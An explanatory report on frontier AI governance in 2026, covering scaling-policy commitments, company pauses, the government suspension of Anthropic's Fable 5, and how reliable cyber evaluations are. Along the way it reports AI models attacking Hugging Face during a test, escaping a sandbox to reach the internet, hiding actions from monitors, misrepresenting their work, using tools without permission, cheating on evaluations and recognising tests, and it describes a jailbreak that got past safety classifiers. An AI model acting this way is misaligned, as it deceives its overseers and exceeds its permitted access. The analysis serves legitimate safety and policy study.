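Anthropic's original 2023 scaling policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if the company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The policy still recommends strict safeguards for the whole industry, but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

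An appendix describes two cases in which Anthropic would still delay. If it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close to having one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise holds "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic will also delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such a model can make this argument, but its own protections do not yet match theirs.

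The appendix contains no promise to delay if a competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards, which is when race pressure is strongest. The promises to delay also cover only "highly capable" models. Anthropic's working test for these is whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. A model could be dangerous in other ways without meeting that test.

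Anthropic told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, as Firstpost reported. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Yet Anthropic also wrote in the policy that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so the prospect of competition was enough to weaken the promise before any rival had forced the company to choose.

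The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its commitments. Anthropic can reply that a limited promise it will keep is worth more than a broad one it would abandon under pressure. The new policy also added regular public reports on the risks of its models, and outside experts will review some of the reports. These would help outsiders judge a release but would not require Anthropic to delay it. By July 2026 the company had revised the policy four more times, and version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) kept the appendix on competitors.

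A year earlier, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) had covered the possibility that another developer would release a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI could rigorously confirm such a release, it wrote, "we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It would have to conclude that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

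This clause is narrower than Anthropic's appendix in one respect, because it applies only after a rival has released an unsafe system. But a company that needs fewer safeguards can launch sooner, and it would not take much to be "more protective" than a rival with almost no safeguards. The condition on overall risk is stricter, but it gets easier to meet once the rival has made the world more dangerous, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the condition.

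### Pauses and withheld models in 2026

Companies also held back models that year, sometimes when rivals were launching theirs.

Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners in April, and no outside finding is known to have caused that decision. The company appears not to have said how much revenue it gave up, though it kept some of the market by expanding the group of partners by June. If no rival offered a model with comparable abilities at the time, customers who couldn't get Mythos had no better alternative, and waiting would have cost Anthropic relatively little.

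OpenAI slowed its work in the summer, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

The company gave a second reason for slowing down. On 7 August it had concluded from its own preliminary tests that it could not rule out that its forthcoming model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability, the highest in its framework. It planned to ask government agencies and independent organisations to evaluate the model later, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A White House official told reporters that OpenAI had "voluntarily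 informed" the administration that it would delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

Astra also tested OpenAI's earlier promise, made in its framework, to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards strict enough for that level. OpenAI paused the work on Astra that failed its new security requirements and let the rest continue. It can argue that it kept its promise, since it had not finally classified the model and was specifying the safeguards as it went. But it wrote the requirements while deciding which work could continue, so the promise left it a lot of discretion. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that the company also announced it was rewriting the framework.

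Nobody outside OpenAI knows what the pause cost. The company wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. It estimated that the new monitoring used extra computing power equal to about 20 per cent of that used by the work it monitored, and this extra use continues after the pause. Experts put the computing cost of investigating the hack at $4 million to $15 million, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), but that estimate does not include the cost of the pause.

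On 20 September OpenAI again stopped training its most advanced models, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. During the pause, it used teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its test environments and fixed the flaws they found. It resumed training 11 days later, on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

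That year METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that study AI safety, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes when they published their findings on 22 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then OpenAI had been training again for three weeks. There is no public sign that the findings prolonged the pause.

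At the end of September, OpenAI cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to a model it had begun releasing that month. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the new model more often misrepresented what it had done and used outside tools without asking permission. The news came on the day Anthropic launched a competing model, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. In November, OpenAI confirmed in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had held the model back, and said that its stricter requirements slow its releases.

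This cancellation is the best evidence that a company will give up a launch while a rival goes ahead. But the finding came from OpenAI's own staff. OpenAI may also have had a commercial reason to cancel, since a model that lies about its work is a worse product, and the company could keep selling the earlier version of Astra. Legal pressure may have influenced the decision too, because Florida's attorney general had asked a court to bar OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks.

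The companies therefore accepted some delay, and OpenAI did so more than once. Their conduct does not fit the simplest race models, in which nobody waits unless everyone does. But the training pauses lasted days or weeks, the companies could keep selling other models, and no evaluator is known to have imposed a delay that the company thought unnecessary.

### Pressure on governments

Governments can also weaken a rule because they fear falling behind. On 21 May 2026 the White House withdrew a draft executive order on frontier AI that reportedly gave the government 90 days to review a model before release. The final order allowed up to 30 days.

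By Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's estimate of the American lead over China, a 90-day delay could have used up half or all of that lead. Fear of China may therefore explain the shorter period, which would fit Trump's later statements about not coming second. But companies also had commercial reasons to want a shorter review, and officials may have doubted that testers needed three months. The change in the review's length doesn't show which of these reasons mattered.

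*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Penalties that might deter a company would not work on a government, since nobody can fine it for shortening its own review.

Administration officials would not write a long delay into a general rule, but they still restricted particular Anthropic and OpenAI models that June. A government may find it easier to restrict a particular model because it can see a specific danger and expects the interruption to be short. Such restrictions also let officials choose which company falls behind.

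### Evidence that would settle the question

The decisive case would arise if an outside evaluator called for a delay of several months, the company's executives disagreed, and a rival was about to launch a comparable model. Supporters of voluntary testing would have their first strong example if the company waited without a legal order, but the case for legal compulsion would be much stronger if it launched.

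Outsiders could recognise such a case only if they knew when the company had planned to launch, when the evaluator reported, and what the company then decided. Companies could give their planned dates to an auditor, who would keep them secret until after the launch. With a few years of these records, researchers could check whether companies wait mainly when they are well ahead, and whether they cut a pause short when a rival launches. Anthropic's policy implies that the company's willingness to wait would depend on its lead. OpenAI's framework requires a public announcement if the company loosens its safeguards because of a rival, and such an announcement would be direct evidence that competition had weakened a promise.

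Researchers would also need to know how many customers a developer loses by waiting. OpenAI could publish how many left in the months after it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, and how many came back. If it lost fewer than 1 per cent of its customers, a fine of 3 per cent of turnover could deter a company from skipping a similar delay, even with only a 50 per cent chance of being enforced. If it lost 10 per cent for a year, the same fine would be far too small even if enforcement were certain.

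## Whether governments have the power to stop a release

A threat to stop a release deters a company only if the government can carry it out. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic cut off access to two new models and persuaded OpenAI to restrict a third. No statute required either company to get approval before releasing a model.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, the company's defensive cybersecurity programme.

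At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs US export controls. The department told the company to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

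Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, although CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the order did not require it to cut off Americans. It did so because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) cites reports that the company had as little as 90 minutes to comply. A program that Willison (2026) had set to message Fable 5 about once a minute stopped getting replies at 9:59 pm, just over four and a half hours after the letter arrived.

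Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how access returned in stages. On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July. The public had been able to use Fable 5 for three days before losing access for 19 days.

### Two accounts of the safeguard failure

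The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws for them and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

The government has said little in public about why this was serious. Its letter gave no details of the danger, and Anthropic said on 12 June that officials had so far offered only verbal evidence. A senior White House official, speaking anonymously to Politico and quoted by the Atlantic Council, said the administration had turned to export controls only after "begging them for hours" to cooperate. If that is accurate, the government was reacting to Anthropic's refusal to cooperate as well as to the jailbreak. Anthropic's statements do not mention such a request.

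Anthropic denies that the jailbreak exposed anything dangerous. It reported that many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration code. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter. If they are right, the order did little to keep this ability from foreign attackers, who could get it from a Chinese model.

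Anthropic also argues that its safeguards worked roughly as designed. Fable 5 uses classifiers, small AI systems that check requests and answers. Anthropic set them to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones. A minor jailbreak gets past the classifiers only for requests within that margin. A more serious one produces a specific harmful behaviour, and a universal jailbreak allows a whole class of harmful behaviours. Anthropic considers the Amazon finding a minor jailbreak.

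Officials could reasonably have worried even if Anthropic was right about these examples. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same underlying model, so only its safeguards keep those abilities from the public, and a small hole in them might lead to a larger one. No public evidence shows that anyone had found a larger one. But Anthropic had an interest in the result of its comparison, and outsiders cannot check that comparison against the government's evidence.

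### What Anthropic changed

The order made Fable 5 unavailable for 19 days. During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so the order made Fable 5 slightly less useful.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick listed the terms in his letter lifting the controls. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 would go only to approved American organisations.

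Anthropic described its commitments in more detail:

- It will give the government earlier access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release.
- It will tell officials about significant jailbreaks and let them test the repairs.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
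- It will help write a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

Nothing on this list requires Anthropic to wait for permission or to withhold a model that does badly in a government test, although Lutnick's phrase about coordinating on future models could imply a broader commitment. Because the two sides negotiated in private, other developers cannot tell what the government would expect of them.

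Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a severity scale for jailbreaks. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could obtain it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon jailbreak would score low on the first two. The companies hope the scale will help governments decide when to act, but no government has to follow it.

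### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to the public on 26 June. After it showed the government its plans and the model's capabilities, the government asked it to start with a small group of partners. OpenAI agreed and shared the partners' names with officials. McNeal (2026) reports in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* that Sam Altman told his staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch, and OpenAI released the model to the public the next day.

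The request delayed the public launch by 13 days. In a post on the day of the limited release, quoted by the Center for American Progress, Altman called it "bad news" and said OpenAI had been planning an open launch.

OpenAI's reasons for agreeing are less clear. Two weeks earlier, the government had taken a rival's best model off the market, which the think tank regards as an implicit threat to every other developer. But OpenAI also had less to lose than usual by waiting, because Fable 5 was still unavailable on 26 June and customers who couldn't get GPT-5.6 could not switch to Anthropic's newest model.

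### Whether a test result stopped either release

Government testers had examined Fable 5 before its launch. Anthropic said that the US government, UK AISI, several private organisations and its own staff had together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the original and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The company did not say when those tests took place, and its summaries may leave out any reservations the testers had.

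The official test results known to the public therefore favoured release. The government restricted the model because of a report it received from a private company after the launch.

No public finding by CAISI or UK AISI explains the request to OpenAI either. Officials had seen GPT-5.6's capabilities and may have had classified results, but they could also have asked for the delay because they wanted more time. Without public evidence, outsiders can't tell whether a test result delayed the release.

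The Fable 5 case meets the harder requirement for a binding decision, which is that it holds even when the company disagrees. Anthropic publicly rejected the government's reading of the evidence but still lost 19 days of sales, changed its safeguards and accepted new commitments. No voluntary test is known to have had that effect on a frontier developer.

But officials were free to decide whether to issue the order that bound Anthropic. No published rule required them to act on a jailbreak of this kind, or would require them to act on a worse one. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. The government did not apply it to everyone, and GPT-5.5 stayed on sale, although Anthropic said that model could find the same flaws without any jailbreak.

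### How a letter to one company can restrict a model

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president control exports of goods, software and technology for national security. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually does this by publishing a list of controlled items, which companies need a licence to send to certain countries. Its regulations also let it write to a single company to require a licence for a particular item. BIS used such a letter in August 2022 to stop Nvidia from selling its most advanced AI chips to China without a licence.

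The requirement can take effect as soon as the company receives the letter. BIS does not have to consult the public first, and the letter binds only the company that receives it. The June letter seems to have worked this way, although the government has not publicly explained its legal reasoning.

Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. This probably explains why the order covered foreigners living in America and Anthropic's own staff.

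The Act's penalties are far heavier than those in the state AI laws. It allows up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations and a civil fine of $300,000 (adjusted upward for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. If each sale counted as a separate violation, selling one foreigner a $20 subscription could cost Anthropic $300,000. No lead over a rival would be worth that, so Anthropic had good reason to obey first and argue afterwards.

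However, export law is hard to apply to a hosted model. The model's parameters stay on the company's servers, and the customer receives only answers. BIS has advised in the past that a customer who uses software on someone else's server, without downloading it, does not receive an export of that software. It is therefore unclear what Anthropic was exporting when a user in Paris asked Fable 5 a question. Export law applies more clearly to foreign employees who could access the parameters themselves.

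The Atlantic Council adds that export controls normally target a defined use, such as developing a weapon. The June order covered any use of the models by a foreigner, so a hospital in Paris could not use Fable 5 to write letters to patients. But an American criminal would have kept access if Anthropic had been able to tell which users were American.

The letter ended public access in the United States only because Anthropic could not distinguish Americans from foreign nationals among its users. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's note, advises developers to evaluate whether they need controls for checking users' nationality. A developer with these controls could keep selling to Americans after a similar letter. Export controls would then restrict a release without stopping it, and would not address misuse by Americans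 at home.

The tool is even weaker against open-weight models. The regulations generally exempt software that anyone can obtain freely, so a letter would probably work only if it arrived before the developer published the weights.

BIS can write more precise rules. For example, its November rule on the data centres that Chinese companies use abroad sets a numerical threshold for computing power and gives the public 60 days to comment, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule covers chips rather than models. It repeals the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export the parameters of the most advanced closed models. BIS had already said it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule.

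### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

The government can also use its purchasing to pressure a developer. It could, for example, refuse to buy any model that had failed a CAISI test. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 shows how strong this pressure can be, although the Pentagon used it to make the company accept fewer restrictions.

Anthropic's contract terms barred using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company allow all lawful uses, and it refused two days later, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On 3 March Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The department then ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

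Hegseth based the designation on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. In August a federal court in California ruled for Anthropic on the first, holding that the designation was invalid under the statute and that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for speaking publicly about AI policy (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026).

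On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), the first statute concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system, while the second covers manipulation by "any person". The majority concluded that a supplier could be a risk without hostile intent, but the dissenting judge thought the second statute also required malice.

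Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have decided by early December.

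The designation keeps Claude out of Pentagon systems and contracts, but it does not stop Anthropic from releasing a model to anyone else. It was also unrelated to any test of dangerous capabilities. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) interprets the ruling as covering suppliers that might limit functions the government considers necessary. A developer that withdrew a model from military customers after a bad test result might also fit that description, so the designation could discourage caution.

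### What a court might say about an export letter

Anthropic negotiated its way out of the June order, and no court appears to have ruled on it. A developer that sued would be at a disadvantage because Congress exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from ordinary judicial review. It would have to show that the Act gave BIS no power to issue the order or that the order violated the Constitution, and arguing that the decision was unreasonable would not be enough.

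The D.C. Circuit's ruling suggests that some judges would side with the government. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in the statute in the government's favour because national security was at stake. It also excused the department's failure to follow the procedure the statute required before the designation took effect. Judges who took this approach might accept that access to a hosted model is an export and excuse a letter that gave hardly any reasons.

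The California ruling is more favorable to a developer. The court held the government to a narrow statutory definition and examined its motives. A judge who reviewed an export letter the same way might ask why BIS had restricted one company's model but left others with the same ability on sale. Anthropic could also have cited its dispute with the Pentagon as evidence of retaliation, although the Commerce Department lifted its controls within three weeks while the Pentagon kept fighting.

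How long a court case takes may matter more than the legal doctrine. The California judgment came almost six months after the designation, whereas Fable 5 was back on sale in 19 days. Courts can block an order temporarily while a case continues, but a developer losing customers every day may still prefer to settle.

OpenAI would have had an even weaker legal case, because it had agreed to a request. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies to suppress views the officials dislike. The government's reported concern about GPT-5.6 was security, not viewpoint, so the precedent might not help OpenAI.

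### Is this licensing?

In his analysis for the Center for American Progress, Adam Conner concedes that no single step created a licensing system. He argues that together, the steps amount to one, because the president now decides what standards a new model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it.

Reporting from July supports part of this. Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration had begun to dictate which companies could use the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice themselves. A White House official denied to CNBC that the administration approves private companies' releases.

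The denial is legally correct for most models. No general rule makes it unlawful to release a frontier model without a government licence, and clause 3(c) of the June executive order disclaims any such requirement. Ball and Frazier also doubt that existing statutes give the president a secure basis for compelling tests. Without that basis, a president could hardly claim a general power to license releases.

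The denial is less convincing for Mythos 5, whose partial return in June followed what Anthropic called "the US government's approval". It is also a little artificial for any model that only selected customers can use, because if officials choose the customers, they largely control the release.

Conner's description is better as an account of how companies behave. A developer that expects an export-control letter if it ignores a request will treat the request as an order. But a company might also comply because it finds the review useful, wants government contracts, or expects to wait only a few days. Nobody can tell these motives apart until a developer refuses and the government either acts or does nothing.

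The dispute is harder to settle because the framework is unpublished. Conner notes in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders still don't know which models it covers, or whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, UK AISI could lose early access to American models.

Anthropic said in its 12 June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Conner also wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models. Anthropic and Conner disagree with the administration mainly about whether Congress should write the rules and whether the rules should be public.

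### Use of the power since July

The government reviewed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in September. Altman said the process was not mandatory, "but we of course did it", according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is Google’s most ambitious AI model yet* reported that when Google announced the model on 30 September, it said it would release it widely only after finishing tests with US agencies and a small group of partners. Google thus let the length of government testing affect its launch date, but it did not promise to accept an adverse result.

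The government appears not to have issued a second export-control order against a model by early December 2026. On 3 December, officials met the companies that had signed the White House Accord and repeated the government's view that recent discoveries by AI companies in cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The government was publicly judging a possible danger, which it had not done when it restricted Fable 5.

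OpenAI and Google both accepted government testing of their newest models, so the government has not had to show what it would do to a developer that declined. The June order is still the only known case in which the government overruled a frontier developer that openly disagreed, and it came after the model was already public.

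## Whether tests can support a decision to withhold a model

Anthropic never disputed that Amazon's researchers had got past one of Fable 5's safeguards. It disputed that this made the model dangerous enough to restrict. Any government that wants to withhold a model because of a test will face the same argument, because getting from a score to a decision takes a chain of claims:

1. Task result: the model completed a simulated attack in 3 of 10 runs.
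2. Capability: the model can take over a company network of this kind without human help.
3. Harm: if the model were on sale, criminals would use it to break into real networks that they couldn't break into otherwise.
4. Safeguards: the filters and access checks on the released version would not stop enough of those criminals.

Each claim can be true while the next is false, so confidence falls with each step. An evaluator who is 80 per cent confident of each of the last three claims, assuming the earlier ones hold, is only about 51 per cent confident that releasing the model would cause serious harm.

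### What ten runs can show

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small corporate network. In April 2026, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, according to The Decoder. In May, a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the model completed the attack in 6 of 10 runs, AISI reported.

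The success rate seems to have doubled, but ten runs are too few to be sure. Statisticians express this doubt as a 95 per cent confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate about 95 times in 100. The Wilson method works well for small samples. If p is the share of successful runs and n is the number of runs, the ends of the interval are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

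where z is 1.96. For 3 of 10 the interval runs from about 11 to 60 per cent, and for 6 of 10 from 31 to 83 per cent. The intervals overlap, so both checkpoints could have the same true success rate. If they did, chance alone would split nine successes between two sets of ten runs at least this unevenly about 37 per cent of the time.

A single genuine success is still enough to show that a model can complete the attack under the conditions of the test. Mythos Preview's successes therefore show that it could take over this network, even without an exact success rate. Showing that a model can't do something is much harder. A model that failed all ten runs could still have a success rate of up to 28 per cent, and its successor may do better. No model had completed UK AISI's second simulation, Cooling Tower, until the newer Mythos checkpoint did so in 3 of 10 runs.

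The success rate matters when an attacker can't keep trying. At 11 per cent, an attacker would need 20 independent attempts to have a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. At 60 per cent, three attempts would be enough. An attacker might easily make 20 attempts on poorly protected companies, but a bank's security team would probably notice long before the twentieth.

UK AISI's more recent results are much clearer. On 1 December it published tests on Zero Energy, a harder simulation with no planted route to the target. Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The confidence interval for GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate starts at 76 per cent, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

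### Cheating, budgets and mistakes

Success on a test is evidence of a capability only if the model did the task the evaluators intended. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model might, for example, find the answer stored in the test environment instead of working it out.

A test result can depend heavily on how evaluators score a model's cheating. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and 71 hours under an intermediate treatment. If a law withheld every model with a time horizon above 40 hours, a working week, GPT-5.6 Sol could be released under the first scoring method but not under the other two.

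It isn't obvious whether a test should count cheating as failure. It should if the evaluator wants to know whether a model can do a job. But a criminal doesn't care whether the model follows the rules, and a model that cheats on a test may also be able to get past a company's defences.

Evaluators must also decide how much computing power to give the model. UK AISI's April test allowed 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model processes), and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit. The institute later found that raising such limits changes how capable a model appears and how fast frontier models seem to improve. A low score can therefore mean that the evaluators ended the test too early. UK AISI described its Zero Energy results as a minimum, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

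A mistake in setting up a test can make it easier than intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that a wrongly configured router in Zero Energy let the models reach protected internal services from the start. They had no passwords, but they did not have to break in from outside. The results are therefore strong evidence that the two models can take over such a network once they have a foothold, but hardly any evidence that they can get one.

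### From capability to harm

Simulated networks differ from real ones. The Last Ones has no defenders. Zero Energy had automated protection software but no security staff watching for intruders. UK AISI had also switched off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords because it worked badly with the simulation. The network had no cloud services, which most companies now use.

Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the results did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*). He believes the newest models can probably break into some British organisations on their own (Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque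 más difícil del Reino Unido*). If those organisations included hospitals, a regulator might have reason enough to delay a release without showing that every organisation was at risk.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several cyber tests, yet no cyber catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch. UK AISI's results for the two models were close. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 runs, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, although UK AISI's May figures give 3 of 10.

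This is a good argument against expecting disaster soon after every high score. But developers usually sell frontier models with filters, so the absence of a disaster after GPT-5.5's launch may only mean that its filters worked. Investigators also may not know which model an attacker used, if any. In late November, an AI-assisted attack cut off many of the online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions for days. When UK AISI published its Zero Energy results, the government had not yet said who was responsible, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

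Evidence of the gap between scores and harm is more direct in biology. Models from mid-2025 did well on written tests of biological knowledge, raising fears that they could guide beginners through dangerous laboratory work. A randomised trial published in 2026 tested this with 153 novices and found no significant benefit from using those models. An official who relied on the written tests alone would probably have overestimated how much the models helped.

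However, a trial of this size could easily miss a moderate effect. If half of the novices had a model and 20 per cent of those without one completed a task, the model would have to raise that rate to about 40 per cent for the trial to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The trial is also weak evidence about models released more than a year later, and nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models.

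Attackers may also be able to use another model instead, as Anthropic argued about Fable 5. UK AISI found in July that leading open-weight models had about the same cyber abilities as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Withholding a closed model might therefore keep its abilities from criminals for only about half a year.

### Whether the safeguards are good enough

UK AISI often tests models with the developer's cyber classifiers switched off, and it acknowledges that public users face different conditions. OpenAI made the same point about Zero Energy, telling reporters that UK AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter safeguards.

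OpenAI's objection is fair, but it raises the question of whether those safeguards work. In February 2026 UK AISI published an automated method for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A filter that stops 99 per cent of attempts may also fail against a persistent attacker. If each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once. A developer that bans suspicious users after ten attempts cuts that chance to about 10 per cent. Evaluators therefore have to test the account checks and monitoring as well as the filter.

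A developer can accept an alarming finding about a model's capabilities and still release it because the developer trusts its own safeguards. OpenAI found that Astra could break out of a web browser's protections and run commands on the computer underneath. The model also combined several flaws in a well-protected operating system to gain full control of it. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level, then strengthened its safeguards and released the model based on its own judgement of them.

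### Models that recognise a test

Models sometimes write in their reasoning that they are probably being tested. If a model behaves better when it thinks someone is checking, good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of how it will behave for customers. A model could also hide an ability by deliberately doing badly on a test. OpenAI found that Astra, when told to do this, could do it without being detected by monitors, but that doesn't show that the model would do it unprompted.

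Apollo Research, a private testing organisation, had three days to test a nearly final version of Astra for deception and sabotage. At the highest reasoning setting, the model expressed awareness of being tested in about half of the samples. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published at launch, reports Apollo's view that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way. Transformer, a news site about AI, raised a similar concern that Astra might be behaving well in order to pass the tests.

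A model that recognizes a test can also look worse than it is, since it might attack a target only because it has worked out that the target is fake. But models can be wrong about what is fake. UK AISI noted that in earlier incidents, models had described real parts of their surroundings as simulated, then acted outside their instructions.

### The test of GPT-6 Astra

UK AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra examined what the model would choose to do, whereas The Last Ones and Zero Energy examined what it could do. The evaluators checked whether Astra would attack software outside a cybersecurity exercise when the exercise was difficult, earlier attempts had failed, and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other AI models simulated the computers and websites, so Astra could not reach any real system.

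In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), the evaluators ran each scenario five times, for up to 200 turns, with the cyber safeguards switched off. According to the paper, those safeguards would probably have blocked much of the behaviour they saw.

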